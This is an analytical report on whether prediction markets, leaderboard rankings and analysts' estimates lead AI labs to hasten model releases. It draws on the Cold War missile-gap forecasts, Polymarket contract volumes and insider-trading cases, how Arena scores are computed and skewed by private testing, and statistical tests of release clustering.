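The alarm started in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket several weeks later. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, lists the forecasts that US agencies made in 1960 of the number of Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

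| Forecaster | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number in 1961 at 4. If they are right, the CIA's forecast was nearly forty times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was more than twelve times too high. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies lowered their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, which the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* describes as a "sharp downward revision".

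Assumptions caused much of the error in American estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme. British intelligence had very similar raw material and made more accurate estimates, although it did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The highest American forecast came from the Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs and so had an interest in a large American programme. People who raise money for AI labs have a comparable interest in believing that a rival is close behind.

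According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the "missile gap" compared two future forces, the ICBMs that the United States then planned to have and the ones it expected the Soviet Union to have. President Eisenhower, who had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes, doubted that there was a gap, but the public argument continued, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 election.

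The correction began almost as soon as Kennedy took office. In January 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through photographs from the new Corona satellites and found no Soviet ICBM launchers, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. In February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to fund more missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked after the September estimate whether the planned missile force was now too large, but in November the administration still set it at 1,200 ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,054.

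So a badly wrong forecast helped start a build-up, and better information did not stop it. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare also helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted beyond the Cold War. If labs behave the same way, a false report that a rival is about to pull ahead could lead them to order chips and data centres that they would keep after the report turned out to be wrong.

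It is much harder to say how many of the missiles were due to the forecasts. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes the crisis to the surge in Soviet missile and space activity from the summer of 1957. The CIA had an obvious reason to play down its mistake, but Americans would have reacted to Sputnik without any forecast. The Kennedy administration also had other reasons for a large force. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had many medium-range missiles, and the 1,200 ICBMs were planned for later in the decade, when the Soviet force was bound to be larger.

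Public release forecasts may matter even though a lab usually knows more about its rivals than the public does. Eisenhower also knew more than the public, but voters and Congress did not have his information, and the next president had promised them a response. A lab's executives may likewise think that a market price or a leak is wrong and still have to answer to investors who believe it.

### Forecasts or competition

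Only in the film and missile cases is there evidence that anyone reacted to a forecast before the predicted event. The studios' reactions are better measured, and they were small. Studios moved the opening of a finished or nearly finished film by a few weeks, usually to avoid a rival. The reaction to the missile forecasts was far larger and affected development itself, but nobody can separate it cleanly from the reaction to Sputnik.

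The evidence on protein structures shows how competition affects quality when no one has a forecast, and the drug companies were responding to failures that had already happened. Announced software dates were often wrong, but their effect on rival developers is still only a prediction from models. None of the five fields has a documented case of a competitor cutting its safety testing because of a public forecast about a rival.

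## What prediction markets, leaderboards and analysts tell the labs

A lab has its own sources on its rivals, so a public forecast can change its plans only by adding to what it already knows. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews research on the similar question of what company managers can learn from share prices. It distinguishes a price's accuracy from its usefulness to the person making the decision. A manager learns nothing from even a very accurate price if traders have worked out only what the manager already knows, but can learn from the price if traders know less overall and have a few facts the manager lacks.

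How far a lab should move its estimate of a rival's launch date toward the market's depends on where the traders got their information, which the lab usually can't see. Suppose a lab starts out thinking there is an even chance that a rival will launch within two weeks, and its own sources raise this to 60%. A contract on the launch trades at 75 cents, implying a 75% chance. If the traders have only read the same public posts as the lab, the lab should stay at 60%. If their evidence is entirely separate, the lab should multiply its own odds of 1.5 to 1 by the traders' 3 to 1, which gives 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

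### The contracts and the money behind them

Most of the money goes into Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company has the best model. The figures below come from PolymarketScan's *GPT-6 released by…?* and the market-tracking sites Accrue and Struct.

| Polymarket contract | Money traded |
|---|---|
| Best model at the end of January 2026 (25 companies) | $29.0 million |
| Best model at the end of February 2026 (25 companies) | $22.5 million |
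| Gemini 3.0 released by 30 November 2025 | $6 million |
| Gemini 3.0 released by 31 October 2025 | $4 million |
| GPT-6 released (four deadlines, spring 2026) | $288,150 |
| GPT-5.6 released by 30 June 2026 (early snapshot) | $707 |

More than 3,500 traders took part in each of the Gemini contracts, compared with 23 in the GPT-5.6 contract when Struct recorded it. Prices in a market as small as the GPT-5.6 one can be badly wrong, because a little money can move them and correcting them earns little. Prediction markets together trade billions of dollars a month, but Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) put sports betting at roughly 90% of activity on Kalshi.

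Heavy trading doesn't guarantee good information either. About a quarter of the January money, $7.5 million, went into the contract on Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, and that contract paid nothing. Some Polymarket volume is also wash trading, in which accounts trade back and forth without changing their holdings. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) flagged 13.8% of shares traded as wash trades in the markets they studied for *Whether Is Not When*.

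A launch contract pays if the public can use the model by the deadline, and the main evidence is the lab's announcement. As with GPT-6 Astra, the naming rules can mean that the price doesn't reflect what a rival cares about. Under the GPT-5.6 contract, a release called GPT-5.7 would have counted, but one called GPT-6 would not. However, Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found formal settlement disputes in only 0.31% of 802,863 Polymarket contracts, or about 2,500.

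### How well prices date an event

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how accurately traders predict AI launches, and individual cases vary in how useful they would be to a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that a week earlier, the market priced a release by 23 April at 64% and by 30 April at 89%. Traders therefore favoured the right week, but gave a 25% chance to the week after it. The price for 23 April then rose to 93% after a leak in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A competitor could have read the same leak, just as it could have read OpenAI's post before the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

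These cases drew attention because a launch happened, so they can't show how often traders wrongly expected one. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts. They collected 338 series of contracts, each covering one event with several deadlines, and included the series whose event never happened.

Prices for the same event with different deadlines can be combined to separate whether traders expect it to happen from when they expect it. On February 21, 2026, a week before the US struck Iran, traders put the chance of a strike at 75% by the end of the year and 20% by the end of February. These prices implied that if a strike came by the end of the year, there was a 27% chance it would come by the end of February (0.20/0.75).

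Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. On an average day, the prices of a series contained 0.25 bits about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The timing figure is so small, and the series so closely related, that the true value could be zero.

Fan and colleagues also inferred a date from the prices, taking the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more. One day before the event, that date was a median of 18 days too late, and it was within three days of the actual date in only 11 of 42 cases. In a further eight cases, no deadline had reached 50 cents. Traders sometimes expected events too early. In mid-January, they put the chance of a strike on Iran by the end of that month at 78%.

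Traders may predict AI launches better than these results suggest. A day in advance, they had correctly predicted only 56% of the unscheduled conflict events, but all 51 of the central-bank decisions, whose dates were public. Among the conflict events, the median price was 97 cents for talks and meetings but only 32 cents for military strikes. A launch is probably more like a meeting than a strike, since labs often hint that one is coming. But rivals see the same hints, so the extra accuracy these give the price is of little use to them.

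If launch prices had the same bias as the conflict prices, a lab that relied on them would expect its rivals to launch later than they did. It would then have less reason to bring its own launch forward.

### Trades by people inside the labs

Rivals are most likely to learn something new from a forecast when it reflects inside information. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, cites an internal message from Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications. OpenAI did not disclose the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned a launch date.

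The same report describes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, or wallets, as suspected insider trades on OpenAI since March 2023. The company looked at each wallet's age, trading history and stake. The bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome.

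The browser case suggests someone may have known the date, but doesn't prove it. One person can own several wallets, and a rumour can bring in many people at once. A rival watching the trades would also need to know how often new wallets bet heavily on launches that didn't happen. Even a rival that read the signal correctly would have had less than two days' warning, about as much as the November leak about OpenAI gave.

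Some bets come earlier. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that over about a week in December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made just over $13,000 in total. In *Prediction markets*, The Deep View doubted that anyone would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars, but the dismissal reported in February shows that at least one employee took such a risk.

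An insider also has a reason to hide what they know. Suppose an employee is certain of a launch, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 40 cents. Each share bought at that price earns 60 cents, but buying quickly pushes the price up, and a share bought at 80 cents earns only 20. The employee therefore does best by buying slowly, which keeps the price too low for longer. If they have little money to bet, they may never push it close to $1.

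Similar trades occur across Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 contracts on all subjects and flagged 210,718 wallet-contract pairs as suspicious. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million. Profitability was one of the five signals Mitts and Ofir used to flag pairs, which would raise the win rate even if nobody had inside information. They found the win rate far too high to be explained by chance, but acknowledge they can't rule out coincidence in any particular case.

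It is harder still to measure how much inside information the price reflects before the news breaks. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to do this for 12,708 contracts on subjects where insider trading is plausible. The calculation was possible for only 88 of them, and only 12 results held up when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. Many of the contracts in known insider cases were worded too vaguely to establish when the event happened.

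A rival may learn no more from watching the traders than from watching the price. Fan and colleagues checked whether recent purchases of the conflict contracts by new accounts, by the largest accounts or by accounts with a record of good timing helped to predict an event within one or three days. The purchases did not improve predictions that already took the current price into account.

Polymarket has also changed its attitude to insiders. In 2025 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had rewritten its rules to ban trading by people who might have confidential information or could influence the outcome. If the ban works, rival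 labs will learn less from Polymarket's prices.

The best-known criminal case from an AI company concerns bets on search rankings rather than a model launch. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo of using the company's confidential data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* explains that he had allegedly looked up which people would top Google's search rankings for the year. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, a personal blog post by Dubach, reports that the same wallet also made more than $150,000 on the timing of Gemini 3.0. That trading would be more relevant here, but the charges as reported don't cover it.

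Labs may have better sources than public markets. The Deep View reports that Google and Anthropic have built internal prediction markets. Employees who trade there can draw on conversations and technical knowledge that few outside traders have, although Asterisk notes that past trials of internal markets at companies were small.

### How votes become a ranking

Leaderboards have a different weakness. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A model's share of wins would be a poor measure, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead finds the set of scores that best explains all the votes together, using a method called the Bradley–Terry model. The difference between two scores gives the chance that voters will prefer one model's answer. If model A is *D* points ahead of model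 B, that chance is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives A a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 17 points gives it 52%.

The scores are fair only if they come from a representative set of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, so they had both an interest in the result and direct experience of how Arena works.

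To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap this size is normal chance variation. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

A company that submits many versions of a model can gain a useful lead by luck alone. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of about 10, and the best of 27 equally good models will on average score about two standard errors too high, or about 20 points. If the versions differ in quality, the company gains more. Singh and colleagues also simulated this, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in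 another.

Large companies also had more of Arena's data to train on, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test similar to Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. A high score may therefore reflect how hard a lab has worked to do well on Arena as much as how capable its models are.

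This should make a ranking less informative to a rival than to the public. The large labs took part in the private tests, so they know how much a lead of a few points means. Their customers and investors may not know this, and a lab may have to answer to them anyway. Bond and colleagues describe a similar effect among company managers, who respond to the share price because their pay depends on it, even if they learn nothing from it.

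Private testing can also reveal an upcoming launch. Arena voters may come across an unreleased model under a false name, and a rival that recognises it will know that a launch is probably near. Singh and colleagues, working outside Meta, traced the 27 versions it tested privately, but they published only after Llama 4 was out.

Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025. Contrary Research's *LMArena* describes how Arena grew from a student-run project at UC Berkeley into a company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. No later audit appears to have checked whether it does so. Bettors have come to depend more on Arena, and the rules for settling their bets have become more detailed.

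### Bets that settle on a ranking

Polymarket's contract on the best model at the end of 2026 depends on the ranking at noon New York time on December 31. According to Struct, the rules use the version of the ranking that doesn't correct for style, such as answer length. If models tie on rank, the contract pays on the one with the higher unrounded score. A fraction of a point could therefore decide millions of dollars in bets, even though identical copies of a model can end up 17 points apart.

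Bets on an unreleased model's score might help labs pace themselves against rivals, but they also depend on small differences in that score. In June 2026, Struct listed contracts on the first Arena score of Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model. The prices implied that a score between 1530 and 1539 was certain, so the result was probably already out. Traders had put about $480,000 into four of these contracts, whose thresholds were only ten points apart, so much of what they were trying to predict was noise.

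Such contracts pay out based on which company leads on the settlement day. If that is the 30th, a company that takes first place that day wins its backers the full amount, even if it loses the lead two days later. Backers of a rival that led for the previous 29 days get nothing. The lab earns nothing from the bet. An employee who had placed a bet could gain by pressing for a different launch date, but Polymarket's new rules forbid that. The company's reward is the publicity of being first on Arena, which it would get without any betting.

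Google's Gemini took first place on the leaderboard on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and a new version of Gemini took it back a day later. A day is too short to develop a new model, but Singh and colleagues suggest that the labs were testing several versions at once, so they probably responded by choosing which one to publish. These were reactions to launches that had already happened, and they are better evidence about the timing of releases than about the speed of development.

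A safeguard can also lower a model's ranking. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after announcing it, because of US export controls. When it restored the model on 1 July, it added a safety filter that caught some harmless coding requests. In August the model led LiveBench's coding ranking with 85.99 points, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best, and some experts thought the filter had already affected that score, according to 商傳媒. With a lead that small, Anthropic might have lost first place if the filter had been stricter. A lab that cared enough about the ranking would therefore have a motive to loosen its filter, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did so for this reason.

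### How many months behind

Analysts use rankings to estimate how far one group of labs trails another. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that, on 3 December, the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

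Raschka's estimate covers a broad mix of tasks, while Epoch AI's covers only cybersecurity, and how far a model trails the best can vary widely between the two. Epoch AI also published on 16 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due, so its estimate probably doesn't include the model that Raschka found closest to the best models. The difference between the estimates therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. Neither accounts for models that the closed labs haven't released.

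Estimates in months can also change a lot with small differences in score. One way to calculate them is to find when closed models first reached the open model's current score. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 54 from August and 58 from November. In December, an open model that scores 54 is four months behind, but one that scores 55 is only one month behind. A one-point difference, which could easily be luck, shortens the gap by three months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a change of that size in a known lead could alter how much safety the leader gives up.

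A lab could make most of these estimates itself, since it can run the same tests on its rivals' public models. It can also compare those models with its own unreleased ones, which outside analysts can't do without access. It can't learn from public tests how far its rivals' unreleased models have come, and the analysts don't know that either.

Forecasters who looked further ahead mostly underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, were the furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath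 by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These predictions were about capabilities and revenue rather than launch dates. A lab that trusted the public forecasts over its own would have expected its rivals' capabilities and revenue to grow more slowly than they did, and would have felt less pressure to speed up its research.

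## The record of AI release dates

Launch dates are public, so anyone can check for release clustering, meaning that different labs' launches fall closer together than they would if the labs set their schedules independently. Labs may cluster because they respond to launches that have already happened or follow a shared calendar, so clustering wouldn't show that they respond to forecasts. Forecasts could also speed up releases without causing clustering. If they led every lab to launch a week early, the gaps between launches would stay the same.

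### How often labs launch

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dated 67 flagship models that seven labs launched between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between launches fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026) used a tracker with far more models per lab (223 from ten labs). It also measured the gaps between the 27 models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index.

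| Average gap in days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models, seven labs (Segreto) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| All tracked models, ten labs (Keenable) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| New benchmark leaders, last five gaps (Keenable) | – | 147 | 16 | 28 |

The third row shows leaders arriving more slowly in 2026 than at the end of 2025. Keenable's report is machine-made and nobody has checked it, but *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) also found no steady acceleration. Major labs released about 20 models a month from November 2025 to August 2026, with no upward trend. The best score on Artificial Analysis' index jumped by three points or more about every three and a half months.

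These counts differ mainly because they define a major model differently. Segreto gives OpenAI an average gap of 35 days between releases in 2026, while LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists 32 OpenAI models in 180 days, or one every five or six days. Segreto also wrote in July that Meta had launched no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) includes Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta launched that July.

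Measuring labs' pace by benchmark records instead of launches has the same problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) dropped three benchmarks from its measure of pace because variants and resubmissions appeared on them far more often than flagship models did.

### More labs or faster labs

If one lab launches every 60 days and five others start doing the same, the industry goes from a launch every 60 days to one every 10, although no lab has sped up. Segreto calls the industry trend "largely a composition effect" for this reason.

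Based on his own figures, this seems to explain only about half of the increase in launches. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's average gap between launches fell from 103 days to 35, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 29. Together, the two labs went from about 7 launches a year to 23, which is roughly half of the industry's increase from about 13 to 46.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted major models from five labs and left out minor updates. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic launched six, roughly triple its earlier rate, and OpenAI launched five, more than double its earlier rate. Google's rate was flat until it caught up in the second quarter of 2026. DeepSeek launched two without accelerating, and Meta launched none by this count. The five labs together launched 17 models in the year, or one every 21 days, compared with Segreto's 8 days. With numbers this small,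 reclassifying one or two models could change a lab's trend.

SwiftAlerts examined whether labs launch faster when their AI helps to build its successor. It acknowledged that more funding, better management or a decision to launch more often would also speed up launches. Segreto points out that labs used to save their improvements for an annual flagship and now release them in smaller steps. A lab that splits one big launch into four small ones launches four times as often without doing its research any faster.

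### Launches that fell close together

The best-known coincidences since late 2025 are these:

| Dates | Launches |
|---|---|
| 13–24 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (13th), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18th), xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast (19th), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (24th) |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, minutes apart |
| 8–16 July 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.5 (8th), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (within two days), Moonshot's Kimi K3 (16th) |
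| 1–3 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Tuesday), Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Wednesday), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Thursday) |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within hours |
| 29 September to October 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Meta's Muse Wonder, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Some of these clusters depend on which dates and models are counted. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so the July run has three launches if the preview counts as the launch. The models of 22 September were cheaper versions of existing flagships, and Forlini and Nolan noted in *What AI slowdown?* (2026) that neither lab was taking a major step up in capabilities. The autumn run had also slowed by early November, when LMMarketCap listed 37 new models from the latest 30 days, 30% fewer than in the 30 days before.

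A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which overtook it to lead Artificial Analysis' index. Some commentators think US labs hold back finished models to release when a rival launches. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) says the sequence fits that theory but that no public evidence confirms it. Even if the theory is right, Anthropic would have been responding to Kimi K3's launch rather than to a forecast of it.

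### How many coincidences to expect by chance

Suppose a lab's rivals together launch at random, once every 10 days on average. In the three days from the day before the lab's own launch to the day after, the expected number of rival launches is 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Rivals together launch every | Same day | Within a day | Within a week |
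|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 10 days | 10% | 26% | 78% |
| 5 days | 18% | 45% | 95% |

Coincidences therefore become common as the industry grows, even if no lab pays any attention to the others.

Chance alone can also produce runs of launches. At Segreto's 2026 pace of one launch every 8 days, about 8% of launches would be followed by at least three more within 8 days. With some 45 launches a year, that would happen three or four times a year, so the July run is unremarkable. The first week of September is harder to attribute to chance, since at that pace a launch would be followed by three more within three days only about once in three years. But people noticed that week because it was unusual, and with many possible weeks and definitions of a cluster, something unusual will turn up fairly often.

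The launches of 5 February are striking because they came only minutes apart. Two labs that picked random times in the same eight-hour working day would launch within 15 minutes of each other about 6% of the time, and more often if labs favour the same hour. Even if one lab did hurry that day, a gain of minutes or hours is far too small to mean less safety testing.

Release dates collected for another purpose give a fairer test than a set of famous coincidences. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use AI models to analyse data commit to their method before the next model comes out, so that they can't tune the method to get the result they want. To find out how long they would have to wait, the paper recorded the release dates of 20 general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between 7 August 2025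 and 27 May 2026.

The average gap between these launches was 15.4 days, and someone who started waiting on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next one. That is almost exactly the wait expected from randomly scattered launches, about 14.7 days. With evenly spaced launches, the average wait would have been 7.7 days, half the average gap. Random scatter makes the wait longer because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, and strong clustering would make it longer still.

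Counting launches that fell close to a rival's gives the same answer. If the dates were random, about three of the 20 launches would have had a rival's launch within a day before or after, and two did (Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast). About ten would have had one within a week, and ten did.

Twenty launches are too few to rule out moderate clustering, since random dates could easily give an average wait three days longer or shorter. The list also dates GPT-5.2 a day before its release and GPT-5.5 a day after, which matters when the window is a single day. It leaves out specialised coding models, so it misses GPT-5.3-Codex and the coincidence of 5 February. Adding only that model would bias the test towards clustering, so a fair test would have to add every coding model, including those that launched when nobody else did.

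### Weekdays, holidays and conferences

Labs that ignore each other can still launch at about the same time because they share a working week. Of the 20 launches, 16 fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and none fell on a weekend. If all labs follow this pattern and a lab's rivals together launch every 10 days, the chance that a rival launches on the same day rises from 10% to about 15%, and the chance that one launches within a day either side rises from 26% to about 35%.

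The labs also share holidays. The longest gap on the list, 49 days, ran from 17 December to early February. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly attributed the busy first week of September to everyone returning from their summer break. He also said that all the labs were speeding up. Altman has an interest in how people see the race, but a shared holiday would explain why four labs launched in one week without reacting to one another.

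In China, the Lunar New Year has a similar effect. In February 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI all launched models around the holiday, when people spend a lot of time online. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the holiday a Schelling point, a date on which companies converge without talking to each other because each expects the others to choose it. If so, the labs are reacting to launches they expect, but they base that expectation on the calendar and past years and don't need a market price to form it.

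Labs time some launches to conferences, which are scheduled months ahead. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁卡尔, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol around its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Quarter ends seem to matter less, since two of the 20 launches came in the last week of a quarter and one or two would be expected by chance.

A better baseline would keep these patterns and remove only the connection between labs. A researcher could shift all of a lab's real launch dates by the same random number of whole weeks, using a different shift for each lab, and count the coincidences. Repeating this thousands of times would show how many coincidences to expect from the labs' own launch intervals and usual weekdays. Limiting the shifts to a few weeks would also roughly preserve seasonal patterns. Conference dates would have to stay fixed.

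### What a reaction to a forecast would look like

A lab moving its launch earlier after a leak or a jump in a market price, but before its rival had launched, would be evidence that forecasts have an effect. On its face, the first week of September fits this pattern. The odds on OpenAI's Astra jumped between Monday night and Wednesday morning, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all launched before OpenAI did on Thursday.

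But Anthropic launched on the Tuesday, and it is unlikely to have prepared two models for release overnight because of a price. All three labs could have expected Astra for weeks and hurried to release first, or they could have picked that week in July. The public record of launch dates can't show which happened, because it doesn't include the labs' original planned dates.

The odds rose after the leak about GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but the list of 20 models has no launch by Anthropic, Google or xAI between the leak and OpenAI's release. Perhaps none of them had a model ready.

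A proper test needs many such episodes and a way to convert a jump in prices into days. The method Fan and colleagues used for conflicts would work here. They assume that, between two deadlines, an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely on each day. Suppose traders give a rival a 20% chance of launching by 10 June and a 60% chance by 30 June. On that assumption, the chance of a launch passes 50% on 24 June. If a leak raises the two prices to 45% and 80%, the date moves to 12 June, so the leak brought the expected launch forward by 12 days.

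The researcher also has to know when the news became public. Fan and colleagues dated events by the first web report that met the contract's rules. The price typically reached 95 cents within two minutes of that report and stayed near there. No contract settles on a leak, so the researcher would have to find the first post about it by hand.

It is much harder to find out what launch date the other lab had planned before the leak. Internal schedules would be the best source, but labs don't publish them. The market's forecast of that lab's launch date, recorded just before the leak about its rival, can substitute for them. If the lab then launches well before the forecast date, it may have hurried.

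This substitute will make every launch look early, including those that nobody hurried, if prices for AI launches imply dates as late as the conflict prices did. The researcher therefore has to compare launches that followed a leak about a rival with launches that didn't, and check that the two groups were equally early before the leaks.

False alarms would be especially valuable. If a lab moves its date forward after a leak about a rival's upcoming launch, and the rival doesn't launch, the lab can't be reacting to the launch itself. GPT-6.1 Astra might be such a case, because OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 and held it back just before the September conference. Accidental leaks, such as a model's name in a piece of software, are also better evidence than those a lab may have planted in response to a rival's plans.

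The small number of launches is a further obstacle. Suppose the gap between a launch's actual date and the date the market expected has a standard deviation of 14 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting that leaks bring launches forward by a week, a researcher would need about 63 launches that followed a leak and 63 that didn't. At Segreto's pace, collecting them would take almost three years. Detecting a shift of three days would take about 15 years.

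Even a successful test would show only whether forecasts led labs to launch earlier. To learn whether a lab had shortened its safety testing, the researcher would need to know when testing began and how long the lab had planned for it to last. Faster development would be even harder to detect, since it may not affect a launch until months after the forecast.

### Studies that come close

Nobody appears to have run this test. Economists have studied launch dates, but to learn how investors react. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 47 model releases. Because many of these windows overlapped, the study used a regression that let several releases affect yields on the same day.

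Björkegren has to assume that release dates are random with respect to anything else that moves yields in order to interpret the results as effects of the releases. A study of racing can't assume that labs pick their dates independently of each other, because it tests whether they do. Björkegren also used a prediction market to see how early news of a release leaks out. The market on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move on 3 August 2025, only four days before the launch.

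*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that shares in the companies most exposed to growth in AI use beat those of the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around a major lab's release. Investors care about launches, which gives labs a reason to care about their timing, but the study doesn't measure what the labs do.

The closest study of developers is *Racing to Release* (2026), which covers 66,935 models that people built by modifying 805 freely available ones. It measures how many days after the original each modified version appeared and how many competing versions came out in the same week. The developers were responding to a model that was already public, and most had far less to prepare for a launch than a lab does.

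*Real Option AI* (2025) is about the labs themselves. It proposes a theory and a plan for testing it but reports no results. The theory predicts frequent small updates, which are easy to reverse, and long quiet periods followed by a major release. A lab following that pattern would launch at irregular intervals even if it had no rivals.

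## What labs have said and done about rivals' launches

People inside a lab can sometimes say when it had planned to launch before it heard about a rival, which release dates can't show. Since 2022, employees, executives and a few court witnesses have described labs changing their plans because of a competitor. Many of these accounts are anonymous, and most are about OpenAI, so they are much weaker evidence of how other labs behave.

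| Case | What the lab was reacting to | Launch date | Safety testing | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A rumour about Anthropic's chatbot | Up to 3½ months earlier | No reported change | Staff had two weeks to finish a chatbot |
| Google's Bard, February 2023 | ChatGPT's launch | Possibly earlier | No reported change | Google declared a "code red" |
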